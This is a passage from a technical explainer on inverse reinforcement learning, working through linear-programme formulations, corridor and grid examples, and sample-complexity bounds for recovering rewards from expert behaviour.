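According to Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), the factor of 2 is a heuristic choice. In this example, any factor from 1 up to 5 gives the same reward. Above 5, the penalty for the violation in state 3 exceeds the combined gain from the other two states, and the programme returns zero. A very large factor in effect enforces the original inequalities, so the programme again gives the uninformative answer that softening them was meant to avoid.

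The problem nests one minimum or maximum inside another, but it can still be written as a linear programme because p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x. Each sampled state gets a variable t(s), which must be at most x and at most 2x for the margin x over each alternative action. The programme then maximises the sum of the t(s). The same method works if the 2 is replaced by any factor of at least 1. With 26 features, three actions and 5,000 sampled states, the programme has 5,026 unknowns and 20,000 constraints, besides the limits on the weights. This is a modest size for a modern solver.

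The softened programme can also violate inequalities that it could have satisfied. Consider a corridor expert who stays in state 1 by going left but goes right from states 2 and 3. The reward (0.5, −1, 1) makes this policy strictly optimal. Suppose the sample contains states that behave like states 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 1:3:1. The best consistent reward is (0, −1, 1), which scores 8. The reward (−1, −1, 1) scores 10, because the margin it gains in the three copies of state 2 exceeds what it loses in state 1, even though violations count double. Under that reward, however, the expert should leave state 1. The answer therefore depends on how densely the observer samples each region. It would be safer to try the strict inequalities first and soften them only if the best score is zero.

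### The mountain car

Ng and Russell tested this algorithm on the mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning problem. A car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gather speed. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car arrives. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* builds its reward from 26 evenly spaced Gaussian (bell-shaped) functions, and Shaz-5 describes this reward as a function of the car's position alone.

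Although the reward leaves out velocity, the value functions Vᵢ still reflect it because they depend on the full state. A fast car at the bottom of the valley has better prospects than a slow one, even though the driver does not value speed for its own sake.

The true reward is non-zero almost everywhere, which the tabular rule's sparsity penalty would count against it. The feature-based programme has no such bias.

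In Shaz-5's reimplementation, the recovered reward captured the structure of the true one. That judgement is about the shape of the reward curve, and a curve with roughly the right shape could still mislead an agent near the goal, where a small error determines whether finishing the climb is worthwhile. Ng and Russell also ran a second version with the goal at the bottom of the valley, a reward of 1 in the goal area and 0 elsewhere, and a discount factor of 0.99. This version tests whether the method can find a reward concentrated in one place as well as one spread over the whole road.

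### An expert known only from recordings

Both algorithms so far require the observer to be able to find out the expert's action in any chosen state. With a human driver, the observer usually has only trajectories, which are records of the states the driver passed through. Ng and Russell's third algorithm uses these trajectories to compare the expert's policy as a whole with other policies.

The comparison is between the returns that policies earn from a fixed starting distribution. One can treat the start as a single dummy state s₀, from which every action leads to the real starting states with the right probabilities. The algorithm then runs as follows:

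1. For each recorded trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, compute the discounted total of every feature, φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + …, and average the totals over the recordings. Weighting these d averages by α gives an estimate of the expert's return under any reward in the family.
2. Start a list of candidate policies with one chosen at random. Simulate it and compute its feature totals in the same way.
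3. Solve a linear programme for the weights that best separate the expert from the candidates: maximise Σ p(expert's estimated return − candidate's estimated return), summing over the list, with every |αᵢ| at most 1.
4. Solve the forward problem for the resulting reward.
5. Add the policy found in step 4 to the list, with its feature totals, and return to step 3.

No policy earns more reward than an optimal expert, but there are usually far too many policies to compare the expert with each one. The loop adds comparisons one at a time, always using the policy that looks best under the current reward, because that comparison is the most likely to expose a mistake. Parr calls this constraint generation and warns that, in general, it is not guaranteed to finish quickly.

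The algorithm uses the recordings only to compute the d feature totals. The observer never sees the expert's rewards, although The Gradient lists them among the data. If they were recorded, there would be little left to infer. The observer does need a way to find out what other policies would do. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) point out in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* that the algorithm does not need a known policy but still requires a transition function. Juneja's account makes clear that a simulator is enough for steps 2 and 5, so the observer does not need a table of transition probabilities.

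### Two rounds on the corridor

Suppose the expert starts in state 1 of the corridor and always goes right. Use one feature per state, so that the weights are the rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃, each between −1 and 1. The feature totals are then discounted numbers of visits, and because moves in the corridor are certain, one long recording gives them exactly. Three policies matter:

| Policy, starting in state 1 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
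|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (the expert) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always left | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in states 1 and 2, left in state 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If the list begins with "always left", the expert's return minus this candidate's is −R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃. The programme maximises this difference by returning (−1, 1, 1), which gives a score of 2.

Under that reward, states 2 and 3 are equally good. An optimal agent leaves state 1 at once and never goes back, but staying in state 3 is as good as alternating between states 2 and 3. A forward solver may therefore return the third policy in the table, which alternates.

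The expert's return minus the alternating policy's is (R₃ − R₂)/6. In the second round, the programme maximises the sum of the two differences,

−R₁ + R₂/3 + 2R₃/3,

as long as neither is negative. The answer is (−1, 1, 1) again. Raising R₂ loses 1/6 per unit on the new comparison but gains 1/2 on the old one, so the programme keeps R₂ at its upper limit. From here on nothing changes. If the solver returns the alternating policy once more, that doubles the weight of its comparison to 1/3, still less than 1/2. Only after it has returned the same policy three times do the two effects balance, and a fourth copy finally pushes R₂ down. An observer who sensibly refuses to list a policy twice never gets that far.

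The expert is optimal for (−1, 1, 1), so the algorithm has found a consistent reward. But this reward gives the middle state the same value as the right-hand end. If the true reward is (0, 0, 1), the alternating policy earns 1/3 from state 1, while the expert earns 1/2. An agent trained on the recovered reward could therefore be optimal for that reward and still earn a third less than the expert under the true one.

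The method fails because it adds up the comparisons, and "always left" is so bad that beating it by a wide margin outweighs the other comparisons. We can instead maximise the smallest difference, which is also a linear programme. In the second round, this sets R₂ = −1 and R₃ = 1, with R₁ anywhere between −1 and −1/3. The smallest difference is then 1/3, and all these rewards make always going right strictly optimal. The observer should stop once the list includes the expert's own policy, because the smallest difference then cannot be positive for any reward.

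### The continuous grid

Ng and Russell tested the trajectory-based algorithm on a continuous version of their 5 × 5 grid. The states are the points of the unit square. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in one of the compass directions, with noise of up to 0.1 either way in each coordinate. The true reward is 1 in the corner region where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. The agent can leave that region. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

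The features in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* form a 15 × 15 array of two-dimensional Gaussian bumps, so there are 225 weights to find. If the centres are evenly spaced, nine of them lie in the goal region. The observer estimated each policy's returns from 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps.

Cutting a trajectory off after 30 steps loses little, because the omitted steps can contribute at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the largest possible return. Abbeel and Ng's general rule is to choose the number of steps H so that γᴴ/(1 − γ) is below the acceptable error.

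The optimal policy for the recovered reward differed from the true optimal policy by 3% to 10%, but the two policies did not differ significantly in quality when measured by the true reward. This is plausible because, as on the 5 × 5 grid, "up" and "right" are almost equally good near the diagonal, so an agent can disagree with the expert there without losing much reward.

This is a better test than comparing the shapes of two reward curves, since it measures how much reward an agent would earn, but the conditions were favorable. The expert was a computed optimal policy, the features suited the problem, and each policy had 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps, or 150,000 steps. By comparison, the expert in a driving experiment by Abbeel and Ng provided only two minutes of simulated driving, or 1,200 data points. The grid experiment also tests the reward only in the environment where the observer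 learned it.

### When to stop

Ng and Russell continue until the reward is satisfactory, a criterion that leaves much to the observer's judgment. The version in The Gradient stops after a large number of rounds. In Juneja's version, the observer stops when the policy found in the forward step is close enough to the expert's. That rule works on the corridor only if the solver happens to break the tie between states 2 and 3 in the expert's favour.

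A rule that compares feature totals does not depend on luck. In the corridor, the expert's totals are (1, 1/2, 1/2) and the alternating policy's are (1, 2/3, 1/3), so the observer can tell the policies apart without knowing the true reward.

Abbeel and Ng changed the aim from recovering the reward to matching the expert's performance, so they looked for a policy whose feature totals lie within a small distance ε of the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, that policy's return is within ε of the expert's whatever the weights are.

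Abbeel and Ng's loop resembles Ng and Russell's, but it maximises the smallest margin by which the expert beats any candidate policy. It also limits the sum of the squared weights, which turns the linear programme into a quadratic one. The loop stops when the expert cannot beat every candidate by more than ε under any permitted reward. At least one candidate is then within ε of the expert under the true reward, though the observer does not know which. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person test the policies and pick one, or that the observer mix them at random in proportions that reproduce the expert's feature totals. In the driving experiment they ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by hand.

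### The cost of a round

Each round solves a linear programme and a forward problem, and the forward problem usually takes more computation. Exact methods quickly find an optimal policy in a small grid, but in a large or continuous space, finding even a good policy can take a long run of reinforcement learning, which the observer must repeat for every new reward. Parr considers the original trajectory-based algorithm an important first step, though not very practical or efficient.

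Later researchers looked for ways around the forward problem:

- *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* traces the cost to the assumption that the expert is optimal. To check whether a reward fits, an algorithm must compare the expert with every other policy, and most do so by running reinforcement learning each time. The paper gives up on learning a reward and trains a policy directly from the recordings.
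- Boularias, Kober and Peters make a similar complaint, that methods which need near-optimal policies for many different rewards are hardly feasible in large or continuous spaces. They keep the reward, and work from trajectories generated by a baseline policy without a model of the environment.
- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) also keeps the reward and avoids solving forward problems while learning it, but requires known transition probabilities.

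Training a policy directly from recordings, without recovering a reward, saves the most work, but the policy may fail when the environment changes, as any copied policy can.

The feature-based algorithm for a known policy does not need to solve these forward problems. It only evaluates a fixed policy, which is much easier than finding the best one. An observer who can query the expert in any state should therefore prefer it. The forward problems are necessary when the observer has only recordings of the expert.

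### What the features leave out

Both algorithms can find only rewards that the features can express. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) remarks that, because so many costs explain the same behaviour, most practical algorithms need carefully designed features to impose structure on the learned cost. The features therefore add information that the expert's behaviour does not contain, and this information is misleading if they are chosen poorly.

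A poor choice of features does less harm to an observer who wants a policy that performs well than to one who wants to interpret the weights. Suppose the true reward differs from the nearest weighted sum of features by at most e in any state. The return of any policy under the two rewards then differs by at most e/(1 − γ), and the gap between two policies' returns differs by at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 1, out of a possible return of 10. Abbeel and Ng accordingly report that their algorithm loses performance gradually as the features get worse. There is no similar guarantee for interpreting the weights. If a driver avoids the right-hand lane because of its potholes, and the features record lanes but not potholes, the weight on that lane will look like a dislike of the lane itself.

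A weighted sum of features cannot express some preferences, even when the features record every relevant fact. Suppose a driver likes to go fast except when a police car is near. With one feature for "fast" and one for "police nearby", speeding up changes the reward by the same amount whether or not the police are there, so no choice of weights can make speed attractive in one case and unattractive in the other. The observer would have to think of adding a third feature for the combination. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun avoid this need by learning the reward as a nonlinear function of the features. Their method also learns how relevant each feature is to the expert's policy. The linear programme no longer applies, however, because the value function is no longer linear in the unknowns.

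### Guarantees for large and continuous spaces

Experiments with the original algorithms were encouraging, but there was no guarantee about states outside the sample or about the number of recordings needed. The first gap is easy to close. Suppose the observer draws N states at random, knows the expert's action in each, and chooses the d weights to maximise the smallest margin t over those states. What is the chance that another state, drawn in the same way, has a margin below t?

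Imagine solving the programme for all N + 1 states together. It has d + 1 unknowns, the weights and t. When a linear programme of that size has a single solution, at most d + 1 of the states hold the solution in place, and dropping any other state leaves it unchanged. So unless the extra state is one of those few, the solution for the first N states already gives it a margin of at least t. All N + 1 states are equally likely to be the extra one, and the chance of a failure is therefore at most

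(d + 1)/(N + 1).

With 26 features and 5,000 sampled states, the formula gives about 0.5%. It does not depend on the size of the state space, so sampling can work in a continuous space. Optimisation researchers call this sampling method the scenario approach.

The bound applies to states drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If the observer samples the road evenly and the expert brakes hard on one short stretch, the failures may all lie on that stretch. The argument also requires an objective that stays the same as the sample grows, so it does not apply to Ng and Russell's sum of margins over sampled states.

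For recordings, Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)),

where k is the number of features, each with values between 0 and 1. To be within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

recorded trajectories. Neither formula contains the number of states. They are cautious, though. With the continuous grid's 225 features and γ = 0.9, coming within 1 of the expert's return (out of a possible 10) with 95% probability would call for about 410,000 trajectories. Ng and Russell's different algorithm did well there with 5,000 per policy.

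*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* describes the consistent rewards themselves, for a class of environments called linear MDPs. In these, the same features φ(s, a) determine both the reward and the transitions:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′),

where θ is an unknown list of weights and μ(s′) is a known list of numbers for each next state. Here a dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The expected value of the next state is then φ(s, a)·Σ μ(s′)V(s′), so the action value of every policy is also a weighted sum of the features, Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w, with

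w = θ + γ Σ μ(s′)V(s′), summing over next states s′.

The paper uses this in reverse. It first finds the lists w for which the expert's action has the highest Q value in every state the expert has some chance of entering, then works back to the reward. The paper treats tasks with a fixed number of steps and gives each step its own w. In the discounted setting used here, V(s′) is φ(s′, expert's action)·w, and rearranging gives θ = w − γ Σ μ(s′)V(s′). This resembles Metelli and colleagues' formula, but the number of unknowns depends on the features instead of the states. There is still a condition on w for every state and alternative action, so even after the expert has been observed in a thousand states, its action in the next one might still rule out a candidate w.

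All of these results need either known transition probabilities or a simulator that follows them. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning In A Continuous State Space With Formal Guarantees*, drop that requirement. They represent the unknown dynamics with a basis of orthonormal functions, such as sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. A few such waves can approximate a smooth function well, so an observer can estimate a limited number of coefficients instead of a transition probability for every pair of points. Dexter and colleagues prove that their algorithm is correct and bound the number of samples and the computing time it needs. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show how smooth the dynamics of a real car or helicopter are.

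## Errors from estimated transitions and policies

Most observers have to estimate the transition probabilities by trying each action repeatedly and counting how often it leads to each state. The weights in the inequalities are then slightly wrong, so a reward that satisfies the estimated inequalities may violate the true ones. This is most likely when the reward satisfies an estimated inequality with equality, because even a small error can then make it violate the true one.

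Suppose the door between states 2 and 3 of the corridor sticks one time in twenty, leaving the agent in state 2, and the observer tries it 20 times. With probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, the door opens every time, and the observer concludes that "right" always works. The estimated condition for leaving state 1 is then R₁ ≤ (R₂ + R₃)/2, which the reward (0.5, 0, 1) satisfies with equality. But under this reward, state 2 is worth 0.974 in the real corridor instead of 1. Always going right from state 1 is worth 0.987 and staying is worth 1, so the expert's policy is not optimal.

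Collecting more data makes the violation smaller but not much less likely. When an estimated margin is exactly zero, the true margin equals the estimation error, which is about as likely to be negative as positive. Rewards with a zero estimated margin are common because the solution of a linear programme lies at a corner, where some inequalities often hold with equality. For the expert who turns back in state 3, Ng and Russell's programme returned a reward with a zero margin for most values of λ.

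### Three geometric cases

In 2019, Komanduru and Honorio asked when a reward computed from estimated transitions makes the expert optimal under the true transitions. They noted that no earlier method guaranteed this optimality.

They start from a geometric picture. Each combination of a state and an alternative action gives one row F of n weights, and the margin is F·R. One can plot each row as a point in n-dimensional space. A reward R defines a plane through the origin, at right angles to R, and R is consistent exactly when no point lies on the wrong side of the plane. What is possible depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex region that contains them all:

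- If the origin is inside the hull, every plane through it has points on both sides, so only the zero reward is consistent.
- If the origin is on the boundary of the hull, some non-zero rewards are consistent, but each has at least one margin of zero. The expert is never strictly optimal.
- If the origin is outside the hull, infinitely many rewards are consistent, and some make the expert strictly optimal.

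The first case cannot occur as stated, because constant rewards are always consistent. Every row sums to zero, so all the points lie in the (n − 1)-dimensional subspace orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1), and the hull has no interior in the full space. The classification works within the subspace if we read "only the zero reward" as "only constant rewards".

The two-state expert who always switches belongs to the first case. Its two points lie on a line, on opposite sides of the origin. Adding a third state, where the expert stays put although it could move to state 1, gives an example of the second case. The inequalities become R₁ = R₂ ≤ R₃, so rewards such as (0, 0, 1) are consistent, but the expert remains indifferent in states 1 and 2. The corridor expert who always goes right belongs to the third case.

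In the second case, a small error in one point can change whether the origin lies inside the hull. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no finite number of samples is enough in this case. Their conclusion applies to noisy transitions; if transitions are deterministic, one trial of each action reveals them exactly.

### A programme that leaves room for error

For the third case, they propose the following linear programme:

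minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to every margin being at least 1.

This programme is a form of support vector machine, a method that separates two groups of points with a plane, leaving the widest possible gap between them. Here the rows form one group and the origin is the other. The programme needs neither λ nor Rmax, and it rules out constant rewards.

For the corridor, it returns (−0.5, 0, 1), with margins of 1, 2 and 1. This reward has the smallest ‖R‖₁ that the constraints allow, 1.5. Each margin must be at least 1, and R₃ − R₁ equals the margin in state 1 plus half the margin in state 3, so ‖R‖₁ ≥ R₃ − R₁ ≥ 1.5.

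The error the programme can tolerate depends on the problem's separability β, the largest number for which some reward with ‖R‖₁ = 1 has every margin at least β. This equals 1 divided by the programme's optimal value. For the corridor, dividing the solution by 1.5 gives (−1/3, 0, 2/3), whose smallest margin is 2/3, so β = 2/3.

The main theorem states that if every entry of every estimated row is within β/2 of its true value, the expert is optimal for the recovered reward under the true transitions. Let ε be the largest error in any entry, R̂ the recovered reward and R* a reward of size 1 whose true margins are all at least β. The proof has three steps:

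1. Changing each weight by at most ε changes a margin by at most ε‖R‖₁. The estimated margins of R̂ are at least 1, so its true margins are at least 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁.
2. R* has size 1, so its estimated margins are at least β − ε. Dividing R* by β − ε gives a reward that satisfies the estimated constraints and has size 1/(β − ε). R̂ is the smallest such reward, so ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε).
3. The true margins of R̂ are therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε) = (β − 2ε)/(β − ε), which is not negative when ε ≤ β/2.

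In the corridor, each weight can be wrong by 1/3. The sticking door changes the weights in state 1 by only about 0.013, and the reward (−0.5, 0, 1) still makes the expert strictly optimal. This holds however often the door sticks, because under this reward the agent gains by leaving state 1 even if it never gets past state 2.

An observer does not usually know β, but the first step of the proof gives a test that does not need it. If ‖R̂‖₁ is at most 1/ε, no true margin is negative. Komanduru and Honorio suggest using this check in practice. The same inequality can also guard against negative true margins in Ng and Russell's programme if the programme requires each estimated margin to be at least ε‖R‖₁ instead of at least 0. The programme stays linear because it already has variables for the absolute rewards.

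### From errors to sample sizes

The theorem limits the error in the rows, but an observer estimates transition probabilities, and the rows depend on these through the inverse (I − γP₁)⁻¹. If every transition probability is within η of its true value, Komanduru and Honorio show that every weight is within

2η((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)².

Errors accumulate over the expert's later steps, and a discount factor close to 1 gives the distant steps more weight. The final requirement is

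m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ)

samples, where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The remaining quantity, α, is a lower limit on the probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start.

For five states and five actions, with γ = 0.1, β = 0.0032, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7 × 10⁸ samples. With γ = 0.9 and the other values unchanged, it gives about 5 × 10¹³.

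The paper summarises the bound as being of order n² log(nk), with β fixed. This summary treats α as a constant, but the probabilities of reaching the n states add up to 1, so α is at most 1/n and the bound grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk).

### The experiments

Komanduru and Honorio compared their programme with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated MDPs, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each. The discount factor was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. In the main experiments, most of the probability in each row of the transition matrices went to a few next states. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities from trajectories sampled with random actions and gave both programmes the same estimates. A trial succeeded if the recovered reward satisfied every inequality under the true transitions.

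The hard-margin programme's success rate rose to almost 100% shortly after the number of samples passed the theoretically sufficient level. The paper gives that level only up to a constant factor. For five states, n² log(nk)/β² alone is about 8 million, far below the 700 million of the full formula. Ng and Russell's programme did much worse with the same data.

The difference is to be expected if the original programme's solutions often lie on the boundary of the estimated constraints. But the success test uses only the signs of the margins, so a violation in the tenth decimal place counts as a failure. If the worst true margin is −v, the expert's action value is at most γv below the best one in any state, and the expert's policy loses at most γv/(1 − γ) in total, which is v/9 when γ = 0.1. The experiments therefore show that the original programme often returns a reward that violates some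 inequality, but they do not measure how much the violations matter.

The zero reward also passes the test. Ng and Russell's programme returns zero when the penalty λ is large enough, so an observer could have raised the success rate to 100% just by increasing λ. A better test would also require positive margins, or would train an agent on the recovered reward and measure its return under a known true reward.

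### How few samples could suffice

In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) ask how many samples any method needs. They construct a family of problems with two actions. In every problem, the expert's action leads to each of the n states with probability 1/n. The other action's probabilities differ slightly from 1/n, in a different way for each problem. They choose these differences so that the reward built for one problem fails in all the others. Finding a correct reward therefore identifies the problem, which is hard to do from few samples because the problems produce nearly identical trajectories.

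Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how reliably any method can pick the right member of such a family from a given amount of data. It implies that every method fails at least half the time with fewer than about n log n samples. In a second version of the result, where β can be smaller, this sample threshold is of order log(n)/(n²β²).

These lower bounds are far below the 2019 upper bound. For seven states, seven actions, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.0032, the second version of the lower bound gives about 370 samples, while the 2019 formula with α = 1/7 and δ = 0.05 gives about 1.4 × 10⁹. Komanduru and Honorio tested five methods on this case, including Ng and Russell's, their own and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. All five succeeded in fewer than half of the trials when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound, and performance improved only well above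 it. These results are consistent with the lower bound, but the number of samples required remains uncertain across most of the range between the two bounds.

### Estimating the whole consistent set

These guarantees concern a single reward, and a method can satisfy them by finding any reward that makes the expert optimal. In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues proposed estimating the whole set of such rewards instead, so that the observer can wait to choose one until there is a reason to prefer it. Lindner and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to tasks with a fixed number of steps.

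Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error in an estimated reward set by its Hausdorff distance from the true set. They restrict rewards to values between −1 and 1, and define the distance between two rewards as the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other set.

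Suppose a task has one step and two actions, a and b. If the expert takes a, the true consistent set contains all rewards with r(a) ≥ r(b). If the observer mistakenly thinks that the expert takes b, the estimated set contains all rewards with r(b) ≥ r(a). The reward that gives 1 for a and −1 for b is in the true set, and the closest reward in the estimated set gives 0 for both. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is therefore 1.

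Metelli and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the state, the action and the step, small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the set of consistent rewards. This follows from the explicit formula for consistent rewards. If we keep a consistent reward's V and ζ but replace the true transition probabilities in the formula with the estimated ones, we get a reward that is consistent with the estimated problem. The two rewards differ only in the expected value of the next state, which changes by at most the sum of the absolute errors in the transition probabilities times the number of steps left.

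Let ρ be the largest such change. The new reward may exceed the limits of −1 and 1 by up to ρ, so we divide it by 1 + ρ. The total change in any entry is then at most

2ρ/(1 + ρ).

For a task with ten steps and a total error of 0.01 in each row of probabilities, ρ is at most 0.1 and the sets are at most 0.18 apart.

The observer needs to know only which actions the expert's policy ever uses, because how often an optimal expert takes an action makes no difference. But missing one of these actions adds at least 1 to ρ, so the bound on the distance between the sets is then at least 1.

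### Where small errors have large effects

This stability depends on letting the reward vary with the action, which Ng and Russell's tabular formulation does not do. Metelli and colleagues give a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the expert's action leads to state s₊ with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to s₋. The alternative action leads to each state with probability one half. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert is optimal exactly when the reward of s₊ is at least that of s₋.

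Suppose the observer's estimate for the expert's action is slightly below one half. Then the inequality reverses, and the consistent set moves by a distance of at least 1, however small the estimation error is. A reward that depends on the action could compensate for the error by being slightly higher for the expert's first action.

This agrees with Komanduru and Honorio's result, because the separability β in this example is about as small as the estimation error. Metelli and colleagues find the same instability when the reward must be the same at every step, and when the expert's advantage over other actions must exceed a fixed minimum. With a fixed minimum, the estimated set can be empty, because a gap that is barely attainable under one set of probabilities may be unattainable under another.

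### Proven rates

For rewards without these restrictions, Metelli and colleagues prove that any method that estimates the consistent set to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, needs a number of samples of order

(H³nk/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + n),

where H is the number of steps. They assume that the observer can request a sample from any state, action and step. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

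The two terms in the last bracket come from two kinds of hard problem. In one, a single unknown action leads to a good state slightly more often than the others, and the observer has to find it. In the other, each alternative action makes about half of the next states slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The observer has to learn this pattern, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of states.

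A simple method matches the lower bound's rate up to logarithmic factors. It takes one sample from every combination of state, action and step, updates the estimates, and repeats until its confidence bounds are tight enough. But the constants in its upper bound are much larger. For 100 states, 4 actions, 30 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, with the same transitions at every step, the lower bound is about 1.5 million samples and the upper bound is about 4 × 10¹¹.

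Earlier rates look better because they are for an easier goal. As Metelli and colleagues explain, the 2021 and 2022 papers measured the error relative to a fixed pair of reference rewards, whereas the Hausdorff distance considers the worst reward in either set. The 2021 rate for the discounted setting is of order γ²nk/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), and the rate of Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, which explores by running whole trajectories, is of order H⁵nk/ε². Neither contains the extra factor of n, because the observer needs only certain averages over next states to estimate the value of one reward, but the entire row of probabilities to cover every reward at once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves a lower bound for suboptimal experts in the discounted setting that also has a factor of n², and is of order n²k/((1 − γ)²ε²).

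If the estimated set is accurate to within ε, then for each true reward it contains one whose optimal policies lose at most an amount of order Hε. This guarantee from Metelli and colleagues covers the whole set, but practical algorithms return one reward, chosen by a rule such as maximum margin. They list which reward an observer should use as an open question.

Another approach is to assume that the expert's choices are partly random in a known way, so that its behaviour narrows the set of possible rewards before any estimation begins. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach and notes that its framework does not cover deterministic experts.

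### A single unseen state

All these rates grow with the number of states, and using features does not prevent this growth. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove this in *Reward Compatibility* with a one-step task that has two actions and may start in any of n states. With a single feature, the first action has reward θ in every state and the second has reward 0, where θ is between −1 and 1.

If the expert takes the first action in every state, every θ from 0 to 1 is consistent. If it takes the second action in even one state, θ must also be at most 0, which leaves only the zero reward. An observer who has seen the first action in all but one of a million states still cannot tell which set is correct. In the worst case, any method that estimates the set accurately needs at least as many samples of the expert's behaviour as there are states. This is impossible for a car on a continuous road,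 which has infinitely many states, even though the same linear structure makes the forward problem manageable. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* shows that the difficulty disappears if the observer already knows the expert's policy.

But the two experts in this example are almost the same. If θ = 1 and every starting state is equally likely, the second expert loses one millionth of a point on average. The consistent set excludes θ = 1 because of that loss, just as it would if the expert took the wrong action everywhere.

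### From a yes-or-no constraint to a degree of fit

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no constraint with a measure of how far the expert is from optimal. The non-compatibility of a reward is

(best attainable return) − (expert's return),

with both returns computed under that reward from the starting distribution. It is zero for the consistent rewards and positive for all others.

In their example, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a bowl of soup, and chooses the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another differs only in giving 0 for the muffin. The consistent set excludes both, but the first has a non-compatibility of 0.01 and the second has a non-compatibility of 1. In the corridor with the sticking door, if the expert starts in state 1, the reward (0.5, 0, 1) has a non-compatibility of about 0.013, while that of (1, 0,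 0) is 1. The reward (0.5, 0, 1) only narrowly fails to make the expert optimal, which the sign of an inequality cannot show.

The observer chooses a threshold Δ and accepts every reward whose non-compatibility is at most Δ. With Δ = 0, the accepted rewards are exactly the consistent set. Lazzati and colleagues also have the algorithm accept or reject one candidate reward at a time instead of outputting an infinite set.

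The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment until it can estimate the best attainable return for any reward it might receive later. Given a candidate reward, it estimates the expert's return by averaging the total reward over the expert's recorded trajectories. It then solves the forward problem in the estimated environment to find the best attainable return, and subtracts the expert's return to estimate the candidate's non-compatibility. If this estimate is accurate to within ε, the algorithm can misclassify only candidates whose true non-compatibility is within ε of the threshold Δ. An observer who would rather reject a good reward than accept a bad one can lower the threshold by ε, and one with the opposite preference can raise it by ε.

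If the environment has a linear structure with d features, the number of expert trajectories needed is of order (H³d/ε²) log(1/δ), which does not depend on the number of states. States that the expert rarely visits contribute little to its average return, so the observer can skip many of them. For a short list of candidate rewards, the number of trajectories needed is of order H²/ε² times the logarithm of the number of candidates, even without features. In small environments, the amount of exploration is the smallest possible up to logarithmic factors.

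The zero reward still fits perfectly when fit is a matter of degree, because its non-compatibility is zero. Shrinking any other reward shrinks its non-compatibility in proportion. In the corridor, (0.01, 0, 0) has a non-compatibility of 0.01 and so appears to fit better than (0.5, 0, 1), although it expresses the same preference for state 1 as (1, 0, 0). An observer should therefore rescale rewards before comparing them, so that the gap between the largest and smallest values is the same for each. This also excludes constant rewards, because their gap is zero at any scale.

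The measure also requires knowledge of what the expert could have done instead. Lazzati and colleagues describe an expert who always takes the first of two actions and ends up in a state with no reward. The second action, which was never recorded, might lead to the same state or to one with a reward of 1. The expert's non-compatibility with this reward is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. For such data they report the best and worst values that fit the recordings, here 0 and 1. Even unlimited recordings of the same expert would not narrow this range, but a single trial of the second action would if its outcome is deterministic.

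## When the expert is not optimal

Suppose the true reward in the corridor is (0, 0, 1) and the expert makes one mistake, going left in state 2. The inequalities then require V₂ ≥ V₁ in state 1, V₁ ≥ V₃ in state 2 and V₃ ≥ V₂ in state 3. Together they give V₁ ≥ V₃ ≥ V₂ ≥ V₁, so the three values are equal and only constant rewards satisfy the inequalities, even though the expert chose correctly in the other two states.

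Ng and Russell's programme still returns a reward function. If λ is positive, the reward is zero in every state, and if λ = 0, it may be any constant within the bounds. The solver reports success in both cases, and the only sign of a problem is that every margin is zero.

The observer cannot detect a wrong turn in state 3, because the expert then behaves exactly like the one who turns back. The programme can return (−1, 1, 0) with three positive margins, and the observer concludes that the expert likes state 2 best, when it likes state 3 best and made a mistake there.

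### Allowing a shortfall

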